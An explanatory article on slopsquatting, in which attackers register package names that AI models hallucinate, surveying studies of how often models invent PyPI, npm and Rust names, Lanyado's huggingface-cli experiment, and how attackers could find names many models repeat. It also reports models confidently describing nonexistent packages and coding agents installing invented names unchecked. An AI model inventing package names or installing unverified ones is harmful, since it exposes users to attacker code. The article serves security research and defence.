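# Slopsquatting: how attackers exploit package names and other names that AI models invent

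## What is slopsquatting, and how does an invented name become an attack?

Slopsquatting is registering a software package name that an AI language model has invented, in order to reach the people or programs that install it on the model's advice. When language models write code or recommend tools, they sometimes name packages that do not exist. A package name that did not exist when the model gave it is called a hallucinated name. Hallucinated names are a nuisance on their own, but they become a security problem because the public services that distribute packages let almost anyone claim an unused name, and a package can run its author's code on the machine of whoever installs it.

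### Packages, registries and who gets a name

Programmers build most software using packages, which are units of reusable software that developers install by name. One package draws charts, and another connects a program to a database. Public services called registries store these packages. The two that matter most here are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) puts PyPI at about 857,000 names and npm at about 4.2 million.

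A package manager is a program on the developer's machine that fetches packages from the registry. When the developer types a short command, such as `pip install numpy`, the package manager looks up exactly that name and downloads the files. It then does the same for the package's dependencies, the other packages it needs, so one command can bring in many packages whose names the developer never typed. No one checks that the name belongs to the software the developer had in mind.

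PyPI and npm give a package name to whoever registers it first. Anyone with an email address can register one, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov points out. Under PyPI's *Name Retention* policy, if a stranger registers the name of a project hosted elsewhere, the project's owner has no right to that name on PyPI, even if the project becomes well known and the stranger's package does not. The maintainers will never reassign a name against the wishes of an owner they can reach.

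Registries limit which names people can claim and keep. PyPI removes malware, considers trademark complaints and blocks some names in advance for security reasons. Its policy also treats empty packages as name squatting and allows PyPI to remove them, so a well-meaning person who reserves a hallucinated name with an empty package could lose it. On npm, an organisation can own a prefix, called a scope, and outsiders can't publish under it. A hallucinated name is registrable if the registry's rules would let a stranger claim it, and only registrable names are useful to an attacker.

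### When a package's code runs

Installing a package sometimes only copies files, but it can also run code that the package supplies. PyPI carries packages in two formats. A wheel is a ready-made archive that pip, the standard Python installer, unpacks. A source distribution holds source code, which pip must first turn into a wheel by running a build program that the package specifies, as the Python Packaging User Guide's *Package Formats* page explains. The build program runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read the developer's files, including any that contain passwords and access keys.

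JavaScript developers long faced a more direct version of the same risk. The command `npm install` used to run scripts from every package it fetched, including dependencies. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) notes that very few packages need this, mostly ones that compile native code. The rival package managers pnpm and Bun turned the behaviour off first, and npm followed in July 2026. From version 12, npm runs dependencies' scripts only if the developer allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

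The change doesn't stop a package from running code when a program imports it, which the program must do to use the package. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* lists four times when a Python package can run code: at installation, at import, and at two points whenever Python starts, even if the program being started doesn't use the package. In the spring of 2026, attackers published malicious releases of the genuine packages litellm, which ran code every time Python started, and lightning, which ran it on import. In August 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported a campaign of nearly 800 malicious npm packages that had no install script and infected Windows, macOS and Linux machines on import.

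Blocking install scripts may only delay a slopsquatter's code until the package is imported. Someone who installs a package on a model's advice generally means to use it, and the model has often already written the import line.

### Import names and package names

In Python, the name a developer installs can also differ from the name a program imports, and every measurement of how often models invent names depends on this distinction. The standard example is the image library Pillow. A developer installs `Pillow` but writes `import PIL`, because Pillow began as an offshoot of an older library called PIL and kept PIL's import name so that existing programs would still work. The package attrs provides two import names, `attrs` and `attr`. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* page stresses that matching names are only a convention. PyPI requires each package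 name to be unique, but it doesn't enforce any link between that name and what the package lets a program import.

A researcher who collects import lines from a model's code and looks each one up on PyPI will therefore mistake some correct imports for invented package names. Churilov made this mistake and later removed 26 names from a list of supposed inventions because they had come only from correct import statements.

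The confusion is also dangerous in itself. The Python Packaging User Guide warns against installing a package merely because its name appears after `import`, since a stranger may own that name on the registry. A developer who sees a missing-module error and installs the package with the module's name takes this risk, whether a model or a colleague wrote the code. For this reason, Churilov still counts a name as a possible hallucination if a model has told the user to install it even once.

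### From invented name to running code

Published accounts describe much the same chain of events. A model answers a programming question by naming a package that does not exist. Trying to install it is harmless at this point, because the package manager reports an error and stops. An attacker then notices the name and registers a package under it containing their own code. Later, another user asks a similar question and the model gives the same name. When the user runs the install command, the package manager fetches the attacker's package as it would any other. The code runs during installation or when the package is first imported.

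The error message is the only clear sign that the model made a mistake, and it stops appearing as soon as the attacker registers the name.

Churilov assumes an attacker with no access to the model's inner workings, the company that runs it or the victim's computer. Uploads to the registries are free, so the only cost is querying models, about $1,160 for a survey as large as Churilov's. But the attack works only if a model repeats the invented name and a user acts on it without checking it, and the attacker controls neither. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, compare that user to a tired driver who trusts the car's navigation system because it has been right on countless earlier trips.

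The user can also be a coding agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, install packages and edit files. An agent can invent a name and install it without anyone reading the name first. An invented name can also reach many agents through an agent skill, which is a file of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. This happened with react-codeshift, an npm name that a researcher claimed in January 2026 before an attacker could.

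### Older attacks on package names

Attackers were exploiting confusion over package names long before language models wrote code. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a slight misspelling of a real package's name to catch typing errors. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, gives the example of crossenv, which an attacker published on npm in 2017 to catch people who wanted the popular package cross-env. The victim has the right package in mind and could spot the error by rereading the command. npm now refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones.

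Dependency confusion can work even when a developer types the correct package name, because it exploits a misconfigured package manager. Many companies keep private packages in an internal registry. If an outsider publishes a public package under the same name, a badly configured package manager may fetch the public one, for instance because it has a higher version number. The security researcher Alex Birsan publicized the technique in 2021, after using it to run code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, and collecting over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw.

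In slopsquatting, the model makes the first mistake by inventing a name, and the attacker relies on the user to accept it. The user types the name correctly, and the package manager fetches the package with that name. Rereading the command does not help, because the user has no correct name in mind to compare it with. A rule against lookalike names cannot catch every case either, because an invented name may not closely resemble any real one.

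### Lanyado's experiments

Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Vulcan Cyber, described the risk in June 2023 in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* and called it "AI package hallucination" (Lanyado, 2023). Lanyado asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, popular programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. ChatGPT recommended at least one package that nobody had published in response to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser, and more than 80 of 227 questions about Python. Lanyado suspected that old training data was the cause, because the model's information ended in September 2021 and it might also recommend packages whose authors had since deleted them.

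Lanyado then acted out both sides of the attack. He found an unpublished name in ChatGPT's answers and registered it on npm with a harmless package that would report back when it ran. Then, acting as an ordinary user, he asked ChatGPT a similar question, received the same name and installed the package, which reported back. The test showed that every step could work with a real model and a real registry, but not that anyone other than Lanyado would fall for it.

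Lanyado published a follow-up, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, in March 2024, after moving to another security company, Lasso Security. He put 47,803 questions about five programming languages to four models and got hallucinated packages at rates from 22.2% (GPT-3.5) to 64.5% (Google's Gemini Pro). Because the attack needs names that recur, he also chose 20 questions that had produced an invented package and asked each one 100 more times. Repetition rates ranged from 13.6% to 24.2%, depending on the model. Many of the names were useless to an attacker. The Go language has no central registry, so invented Go names often pointed to web domains or user accounts that already had owners, and the .NET registry reserves prefixes for companies such as Microsoft.

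The name huggingface-cli kept turning up. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and huggingface-cli was a command that came with its Python software, not a package. The correct installation command at the time was `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`, but the models had shortened it to the more obvious `pip install huggingface-cli`. In December 2023, Lanyado registered huggingface-cli on PyPI as an empty package.

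Lanyado reported that the package drew more than 30,000 "authentic downloads" in three months. He also searched the code-hosting site GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended it. The installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, included the package. Those instructions named it by February 2024, about two months after Lanyado created it, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024).

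### What the downloads show

The figure of 30,000 has been widely repeated, but it needs care, partly because The Register's article gave more than 15,000 for the same three months. Slashdot's *AI Hallucinated a Dependency. So a Cybersecurity Researcher Built It* reproduced the passage with the lower figure.

More importantly, download counts include downloads by automated systems. Some organisations run mirrors, which are copies of the whole registry, and a mirror fetches every new package. Security scanners and researchers' robots do the same. PyPI does not display download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate", according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* page. PyPI Stats, a website that does publish the figures, warns that mirrors probably inflate the counts of little-used packages, and it has no easy way to separate out the automated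 systems that build and test software. In 2014, npm's *numeric precision matters* similarly warned that npm's own download count is much larger than the number of people who typed the install command. Counts can also be too low, since pip keeps copies of what it has already fetched and a repeat installation may not be counted.

Lanyado uploaded a second dummy package, under a nonsense name, to estimate how many downloads came from scanners. Barker (2017), in *Outstanding questions for PEP 541*, had already suggested using packages that do nothing as a baseline for "downloaded but not used". This baseline accounts for machines that download everything, but not for a build server that reinstalls a project's whole list of packages at every run. A few busy projects with huggingface-cli on their lists could together produce thousands of downloads.

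Download records also don't show why people downloaded the package. Some presumably followed a model's advice, and some followed Alibaba's instructions. Others may have guessed, without a model, that a command called huggingface-cli came in a package of the same name. The package was empty, so it ran no code that could have reported to Lanyado how many separate machines it had reached.

It seems safe to conclude that many people, or automated systems working for them, installed a package under a name that Hugging Face had never registered, and that a malicious owner of that name could have run code on their machines. The Alibaba page is in some ways better evidence than the count, because it shows that a large company published the wrong name in instructions for others to follow, although we can't tell from the page whether the writers got the name from a model.

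Seth Larson coined the word "slopsquatting" about a year later, in April 2025. Larson works on security at the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind PyPI. He and Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who writes about package managers, were discussing what a registry could learn from its records of requests for packages that do not exist. When Nesbitt said the attack needed a good name, Larson combined "slop", a dismissive word for low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting". Nesbitt posted the word on the social network Mastodon, where it caught on. Lanyado's phrase had not distinguished the attack from package hallucination, the model's error that the attacker exploits, but "slopsquatting" refers only to the attack.

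## How often do models invent package names?

In April 2026, Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from large AI companies. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of their responses contained at least one invented name. In tests, small models that people can run on their own computers invented much more, between 16% and 48% of the packages they named.

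Studies measure package hallucination with two rates. The mention-level rate is the share of package references in a model's output that are hallucinated. The generation-level rate is the share of the model's responses that contain at least one hallucinated reference. Because a response can name several packages or none, the two rates can differ widely and can rank the same models in a different order. Lanyado's 2023 experiments counted questions that led to an invented package, which is close to a generation-level rate. Most later studies report the mention-level rate, and journalists often quote a figure without saying which rate it is.

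### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large measurement. It tested 16 models. All of the paper's "commercial" figures come from three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo). The other 13 were open models, which anyone can download and run. The team ran these in a compressed form, as someone with ordinary hardware would.

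Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the team used a language model, Llama 2, to turn each description of a popular PyPI or npm package into a request for code. Each model tested wrote 19,200 code samples in Python and another 19,200 in JavaScript, except for two models specialised in Python, which were tested only in Python. That made 30 combinations of model and language, and 576,000 samples.

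Import lines are not a reliable guide to package names, so the team collected names in three other ways:

- They searched the output for install commands that the model had written of its own accord.
- They gave each code sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code needed.
- They showed the model the original question again and asked which packages would help to solve it.

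Well over 90% of the names came from asking the models. The team then compared every name with complete January 10, 2024 lists of the packages on PyPI and npm, and counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing.

The models produced 2.23 million package references, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were hallucinated, with 205,474 distinct names among them. The average hallucination rate was 5.2% for the OpenAI models and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate. CodeLlama 7B had the highest, inventing 26% of its Python packages and 36% of its JavaScript packages.

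The 19.7% figure is a share of package references, although people often report it as a share of code samples. Each sample led to nearly four references on average, so the two shares can be very different. If the invented names were spread randomly across samples, more than half of the samples would have at least one, but the share could be far lower if the names were concentrated in a few samples.

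It isn't clear whether the 2024 rates are too high or too low. Spracklen and colleagues call them a lower bound, because attackers may already have registered some hallucinated names, which would then have passed as real packages. But the way the team asked for names would tend to raise the rates. When they asked which packages would help with a question, they told the model to begin its reply with a package name, so a model that complied had to name one even though some Stack Overflow questions needed none.

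Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point to another source of inflation. Python comes with a standard library of modules, such as `os` and `math`, that need no installation and so don't appear on PyPI. A study that looks up every name on PyPI will count these modules as inventions. In their tests of small models, this mistake would have raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. They argue that earlier studies made the same mistake, but how much it added to the 2024 figures is unknown.

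For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Lanyado had reported rates four to six times as high as the 2024 rates. Lanyado had used different questions and collected names differently.

Spracklen and colleagues also found that models invented more packages when the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, was raised. At the highest temperature OpenAI allowed, GPT-4's rate reached 8.9% and GPT-3.5's reached 31.8%. The open models allowed even higher temperatures, at which they invented more packages than they got right. Rates were also about 10% higher for questions and packages that had become popular in the past year. Models that named a wider variety of packages tended to invent more of them. The models with the lowest rates also scored best on a test of coding ability.

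In January 2025, Krishna and colleagues' *Importing Phantoms* extended the work to more models. According to Djire and colleagues' summary, its main result is that the rate of invented packages depends on the programming language, the size of the model and how specific the request is, with smaller models having higher rates. Models that scored higher on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, also tended to invent fewer packages. This agrees with the 2024 study and suggests that models that are better at programming in general will usually be more accurate about which packages exist.

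### The same prompts in 2026

Churilov reused the 2024 prompts unchanged and collected one response per prompt from each of five newer models, 199,840 in total. Four of the models are commercial, and one, DeepSeek V3.2, is open. The results below come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, published in November 2026, which replaces all the numbers in the earlier versions.

| Model | Package references that were hallucinated | Responses with a hallucinated reference | Prompts refused |
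|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest hallucinated references (982) but had the highest hallucination rate (5.02%), which implies about 19,560 references in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 1,098 hallucinated references at a rate of 3.63%, which implies about 30,250 in total. Given the same 39,969 prompts, GPT-5.4-mini made about a third fewer package references than Haiku, which is why its count was lower despite its higher rate.

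GPT-5.4-mini named fewer packages mainly because it refused so often. A refusal contains no package references, so it doesn't affect the mention-level rate, but it counts as a response and so lowers the generation-level rate. If we leave out refusals, GPT-5.4-mini ranks third of the five models, with an invented name in 3.1% of its responses, compared with 2.4% for Haiku, 2.7% for DeepSeek V3.2, 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

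Even this adjustment is rough, because the prompts a model refuses may not be typical. Churilov also defines "refusal" broadly, counting an empty response or a bare "none" as one, and some Stack Overflow questions don't call for any code.

The mention-level rate is more useful for judging how reliable a model's package names are, while the generation-level rate is better for estimating how often a developer will run into the problem. The generation-level rate implies two or three bad responses for every hundred questions like these.

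The rate also depends on how it is averaged. Djire and colleagues report both a pooled rate, which divides the number of hallucinated packages by the total number of packages, and the average of the rates for each prompt. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the pooled rate was 47.9% and the average per prompt was 30.0%. The pooled rate is higher because the model sometimes gave very long lists of packages, and these contained a larger share of invented names. The headline figures from 2024 also mix the two methods. The 19.7% figure pools all references, while the 5.2% and 21.7% figures are unweighted averages of the rates from individual tests.

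### How checking the names changes the answer

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave a widely quoted range of 4.62% to 6.10%. The news article *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies") (張, 2026) still repeated it in October 2026. Churilov kept the same model responses in every version and changed only the method of deciding which names were hallucinated, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

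In the earlier versions, Churilov compared names with the package lists that Spracklen and colleagues had released with their study. For the fourth version, Churilov looked up each candidate on the live registries in two independent ways, then repeated the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all the lookups agreed. Because the models had answered in April and the lookups took place in November, Churilov also checked when each existing package first appeared. Names registered after the model gave them, about 1% of the total, still counted as hallucinations.

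For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of hallucinated references fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The 296 references that Churilov removed were of several kinds:

- 189 were the import names of real packages, in code that was correct.
- 51 belonged to packages that already existed when Haiku named them but were missing from the older lists.
- 44 were names that no registry would accept, for instance because they contained a space. They are errors, but no attacker could register them.
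- 11 were uncertain, because the lookups didn't settle whether the package had existed at the time.
- 1 was a variant spelling of a real package.

Import names accounted for the largest correction for all five models. Churilov's table covers about 1,157 common import names, so the study probably still counts some rarer mismatches as hallucinations.

Churilov's program also missed some package names. It read only the first package in each `pip install` command, and it ignored lists of requirements and the commands of other package managers. Missing invented names could only lower the generation-level rate. The mention-level rate could be too high or too low, because the program missed real packages too.

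These corrections matter when comparing studies. Closer checking removed a fifth of Churilov's original count, and the differences between the five models are not much larger than that. Seven of the ten pairwise differences in mention-level rate are statistically significant, but the three between Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini are not.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports a higher rate for Rust, whose packages are called crates. It classed 22% of the crate references in its models' code as hallucinated. In nearly half of these cases, though, the model had referred incorrectly to a real part of Rust's standard library. Excluding those cases, the rate is about 12%. Even that may be too high, because five of the ten most common hallucinated names are an ordinary Rust type with one stray character in front, which looks more like an error in the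 program that extracted the names than something a model would write. Mentioning a crate in Rust code also doesn't download it, because the developer has to list it in a separate file first.

### Have models improved since 2024?

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models perform as well as the best commercial models of 2024, which seems right when measured per package reference. Churilov compares Haiku's 3.63% with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, but the second figure covers only Python. Based on the results published by Spracklen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's rate across both languages is about 3.8%, so Haiku did very slightly better.

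The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the two studies collected package names differently. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages, while Churilov read the install commands and import lines in the models' answers. As a result, the OpenAI models of 2024 gave about 3.4 package references per code sample, and the 2026 models gave about 0.7. That works out at 17 hallucinated references per hundred samples in 2024 and about 3 in 2026. Because the 2024 models had been told to name packages, we can't tell from these figures how much the models improved, if at all. A fair test would put the old and new models through the same procedure, which neither study did.

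#### Open models and small models

The most striking change is in the open models. Their average was 21.7% in 2024, and DeepSeek V3.2's rate is now 4.8%, in the middle of the commercial group. The change in method can't explain most of this drop. When the open models of 2024 wrote Python install commands without being asked, about 15% of the packages in those commands were hallucinated, lower than their overall Python rate of about 19% but still three times DeepSeek's rate.

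Size is a more likely explanation. DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as any open model in the 2024 study. So the gap between open and commercial models in 2024 was also a gap between small and large ones. Churilov suggests that companies now also train their models in similar ways and that cleaning up package names in the training data may bring little further improvement, but did not test either idea.

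Small open models still invent package names at rates like those of 2024. Djire and colleagues tested eight of them, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on requests for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust packages. Mistral 7B had the lowest overall rate, at 16.1%, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the highest, at 47.9%. In each of the three families where they tested two sizes, the larger model had a much lower rate. Google's Gemma 3, for example, had a rate of 38.2% with 1 billion parameters and 18.4% with 4 billion. The tests asked only for a list of packages and used a fairly high temperature, so the rates are not directly comparable with Churilov's. Even so, a developer who runs a small model on a laptop should expect many more invented names than the 2026 headline figures suggest.

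Larger models don't always invent fewer names. In Churilov's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Churilov first attributed this to Haiku having been allowed to reason at length before answering, but withdrew the explanation after finding that neither model had. In Rust, Zheng and colleagues found no effect of size among six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and all had rates between 19% and 22%. They suggest that the models may have seen too little Rust code for extra parameters to help. The commercial models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, did slightly worse on average than the open ones. But if many of the "hallucinations" they counted are really correct names used wrongly, or extraction errors, these results may be weak evidence about whether larger models invent fewer crate names.

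#### Programming languages

In 2024 the models invented package names more often in JavaScript than in Python, with average rates of 21.3% and 15.8%. In 2026 all five of Churilov's models showed the reverse, with rates of 4.4% to 6.0% in Python and 1.7% to 2.9% in JavaScript.

Churilov's explanation is that Python package names follow several conventions at once and often differ from import names, which gives a model more ways to produce a plausible wrong name. This may be right, but the method could also have contributed to the difference. Any import names missing from Churilov's table would inflate the Python rate but not the JavaScript rate. The program also detected `pip install` anywhere in a response but `npm install` only inside code blocks. Djire and colleagues' small models showed no consistent pattern. Three did worse in Python, four in JavaScript, and one did equally badly in both.

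Less common languages seem to be harder for models. In the same tests, most models had their highest rates in Ruby or Rust, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B invented 63% of the Rust packages it named. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 16.2% in Zheng and colleagues' study of Rust, far above its rates in Churilov's study, though Zheng and colleagues' broad definition of a hallucination explains part of the difference. Go developers install many packages by giving a web address, and the small models in *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave.

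#### Kinds of prompt

The effect of the prompts has also reversed. In 29 of the 30 tests in 2024, Stack Overflow questions led to more invented names than requests written by Llama 2. In 2026, the Llama 2 requests led to more invented names for every model. Across all five models, about 5% of references were invented when the prompts came from Llama 2, and between 2% and 3% when they came from Stack Overflow.

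Churilov cautiously takes this as a sign that synthetic requests are less like the models' training data, and concludes that tests using only popular Stack Overflow questions will underestimate the problem in real use. But the prompts didn't change between 2024 and 2026, so the reversal needs further explanation. Newer models may have seen more of the Stack Overflow questions along with good answers. Another possible explanation is that in 2024 the models had to name a package for every question, including the many Stack Overflow questions that didn't need one, whereas in 2026 they could answer those without naming any.

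In both years, however, prompts based on topics that were popular in 2023 led to more invented names than prompts based on older topics. This made sense in 2024 because the models' training data ended before or during 2023. It is harder to explain for models released in late 2025 or 2026. Perhaps newer topics give a model fewer examples to learn from, even when its training data covers them.

### What the 2026 figures leave out

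The 2024 prompts have been public since January 2025, so the companies may have trained the newer models on them. This would make the rates in Churilov's study too low. Churilov didn't write new prompts to check for this.

The study also tested models without tools, whereas a coding agent can search the web or look up a package on PyPI before answering. Agents might therefore invent fewer names, and Churilov notes that looking things up could remove the problem in some settings.

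To save money, Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with the least reasoning that OpenAI allowed, and didn't test whether more reasoning would have changed its rate of invented names or its many refusals. It also isn't certain which DeepSeek model answered, because DeepSeek doesn't let customers choose a fixed version and some responses were labeled as coming from a newer model, V4 Flash.

The newest of the five models came out in March 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones that none of the studies described here has measured. The newest models should do better than these five if the link between coding ability and accurate package names still holds, but Haiku's lead over Sonnet is a reason not to assume this.

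All these rates depend on users asking ordinary questions. A user may also ask about a package that doesn't exist, perhaps because they misremembered a name or copied it from another model's answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes one such prompt, in which a user on a deadline asks for help with an npm package that nobody has published. Of 17 models, 16 answered as if the package existed. DeepSeek V3.2, which invented fewer than one in twenty package references in Churilov's study, gave an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft when asked about it.

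Small models are at least as easy to mislead as large ones. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into their prompts, rates rose by up to 45 percentage points and reached 81% to 95% in Ruby. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports a similar difference for Llama 3.1 8B. After a second attempt, the model's code still contained suspect packages for at most 10% of routine requests, but for 40% to 73% of requests designed to elicit them.

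## Do different models invent the same names, and why?

Language models mostly invent different package names, but a few names turn up in every model's answers and account for a large share of all the mistakes. The attack depends on a single model repeating the same invented name. It doesn't require several models to invent that name, but when they do, one malicious package can reach people who use products from several companies.

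### How often one model repeats a name

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether four of their 16 models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B) repeat the Python package names they invent. They randomly picked 500 prompts that had already led a model to invent a package, ran each one ten times, and counted how often the original name came back. The name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. It came back more than once in 58% of cases, so only 15% fell between two and nine times.

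Temperature settings may explain part of this split. In the main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues ran the open models at a temperature of 0.7 for writing code but 0.01 for listing packages, and most of the names came from those lists. At 0.01, a model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same question. If the repetition test used the same settings, a name that came straight from the original question would almost certainly return, while a name that depended on newly written code could disappear when the code changed. Lanyado found much lower repetition rates, but used different questions and models.

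Still, randomness is not the main source of invented names. Djire and colleagues removed chance by making their small models always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The models still invented 19.3% of the Python packages they named, compared with 24.7% at the usual settings. Spracklen and colleagues only stopped models from choosing very unlikely tokens. If those tokens were causing the invented names, the rate should have fallen, but it rose slightly, by 1.16% on average.

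Lowering the temperature therefore hurts an attacker because the model invents fewer names, but also helps because the model repeats the remaining ones more reliably. A model that always picks the most likely token will give the same invented name every time it receives the same prompt.

Models also tend to repeat other kinds of error. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines factual errors that a Mistral model and a Qwen model made with confidence. The models gave the same wrong answer in 82% to 86% of samples at temperatures up to 0.5, and in about 70% at 0.7. The right answer appeared in fewer than 7.1% of the repeated attempts. Models repeat invented names for agent skills too. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its main invented name 7.8 times in ten.

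All these tests repeat an identical prompt, which real users rarely do. An attacker needs a name that comes up when different people ask different questions. Churilov's 2026 study collected one response per prompt, so it can't show how often a name recurs for the same question, but it gives some idea of how often names recur across questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 1,098 hallucinated references to 605 distinct names, so the average name came up 1.8 times in nearly 40,000 different prompts, though a few names came up far more often than the rest.

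### How much the models' names overlap

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each invented by only one of the 16 models. The number of names fell almost exponentially as the number of models sharing them rose. Spracklen and colleagues found this surprising because some of the models, such as the four versions of CodeLlama, presumably learned from much the same data.

The 81% figure counts each distinct name once, so a name that one model produced a single time weighs as much as a name that ten models produced constantly. Rare names will also tend to look unique to one model because the researchers didn't ask the other models enough questions to see them there. The figure is therefore a good guide to the variety of invented names but a poor guide to how often two users of different models will receive the same one.

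Churilov compared the 2026 models in pairs, using a measure called Jaccard similarity. It divides the number of names that appear on both models' lists by the number that appear on at least one:

Jaccard similarity = names on both lists ÷ names on either list

The result is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini were the most similar pair. Between them they invented 1,005 distinct names, and 344 of these were on both lists, so their similarity is 344 ÷ 1,005, or 0.342. The mean similarity over all ten pairs was 0.219, and the lowest was 0.173.

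These values understate the overlap because the combined list is longer than either model's own. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini invented 1,005 distinct names between them. Counting the 344 shared names twice, their lists have 1,349 entries in total, or about 675 each on average, so the shared names make up about half of a typical list. By the same calculation, two models with equally long lists and the mean similarity of 0.219 would share about 36% of their names.

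Churilov suggests that DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini may have learned from some of the same data or developed similar naming habits separately, but the results can't show which. It is also unclear why Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same company, had one of the lowest overlaps, at 0.176. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern in multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or were individually more accurate. Haiku was the most accurate of Churilov's five models per package reference, yet its names overlapped least with the others'. The multiple-choice finding may not apply to package names, though, because a model can invent far more wrong names than a multiple-choice question has wrong answers.

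Models also agree on invented material other than package names. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote a multiple-choice question about a concept it had made up, and other models tried to answer it. The 13 models, from four families, picked the intended answer 54% of the time on average, well above chance, even though no true answer existed. Models from before ChatGPT could not do this.

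### The names that all five models invented

Churilov uses the term "universal set" for the names that every model in the study produced. The set has 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Earlier versions of the paper reported 127, and that figure still appears elsewhere, for example in a conference talk abstract from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026).

The old figure was wrong in two ways. Churilov's stored data contained 121 PyPI names, not the 109 reported, so the full list had 139 names. Closer checking then removed 35 of them. Of the 33 PyPI names removed, 26 had come only from correct import statements, three belonged to packages that already existed, one was an extraction error and three remained uncertain. The other two were npm packages that already existed.

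Churilov sorted the remaining names by how close they are to real ones. One "edit" means adding, removing or changing a single character.

| Kind of name | PyPI names | npm names | All names | Hallucinated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an npm scope that an organisation owns | 0 | 4 | 4 | 148 |
| One edit away from a registered package | 49 | 5 | 54 | 1,571 |
| Other | 39 | 7 | 46 | 980 |
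| Total | 88 | 16 | 104 | 2,699 |

More than half of the names are one edit away from a registered package, but this doesn't prove that the models were misspelling that package. The registries are so full that many short names are close to a registered one. Earlier versions of the paper used a limit of two edits, which would cover 81 of the 104 names, but Churilov dropped it because it was so uninformative.

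The universal set looks small beside the 2024 finding that most names belong to one model. Churilov doesn't report what share of all the mistakes the set accounts for, but the paper's tables are enough to calculate it:

- The five models invented 2,282 distinct names (1,746 on PyPI and 536 on npm). The 104 universal names are 4.6% of these.
- The five models made 6,363 hallucinated references. The universal names account for 2,699 of these, or 42%.

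Universal names therefore came up 26 times each on average, compared with 1.7 times for other invented names. The definition explains a little of this gap, because a universal name must come up at least five times, once per model. But that minimum would add up to only 520 references across all universal names. Another 128 names came from exactly four of the five models.

Both findings can be true because models invent many rare names, most of which they don't share, and a few common names, which they do share. An attacker who picked a name at random from one model's mistakes would probably get one that is nearly useless with other models, but searching for the most frequent names would tend to turn up shared ones.

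Even the universal names are rare. On average, each came up 26 times in 199,840 responses, or about once in every 7,700. But the prompts covered thousands of subjects, so a name that is rare overall could still be a common answer to questions about one subject. Churilov's figures don't show how common the names were within each subject.

### Why these names?

Spracklen and colleagues call the causes of package hallucination an open question. Researchers usually can't see the models' training data, so they have to infer the causes from the invented names. They have proposed several explanations, which can overlap.

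#### Informal names in documentation

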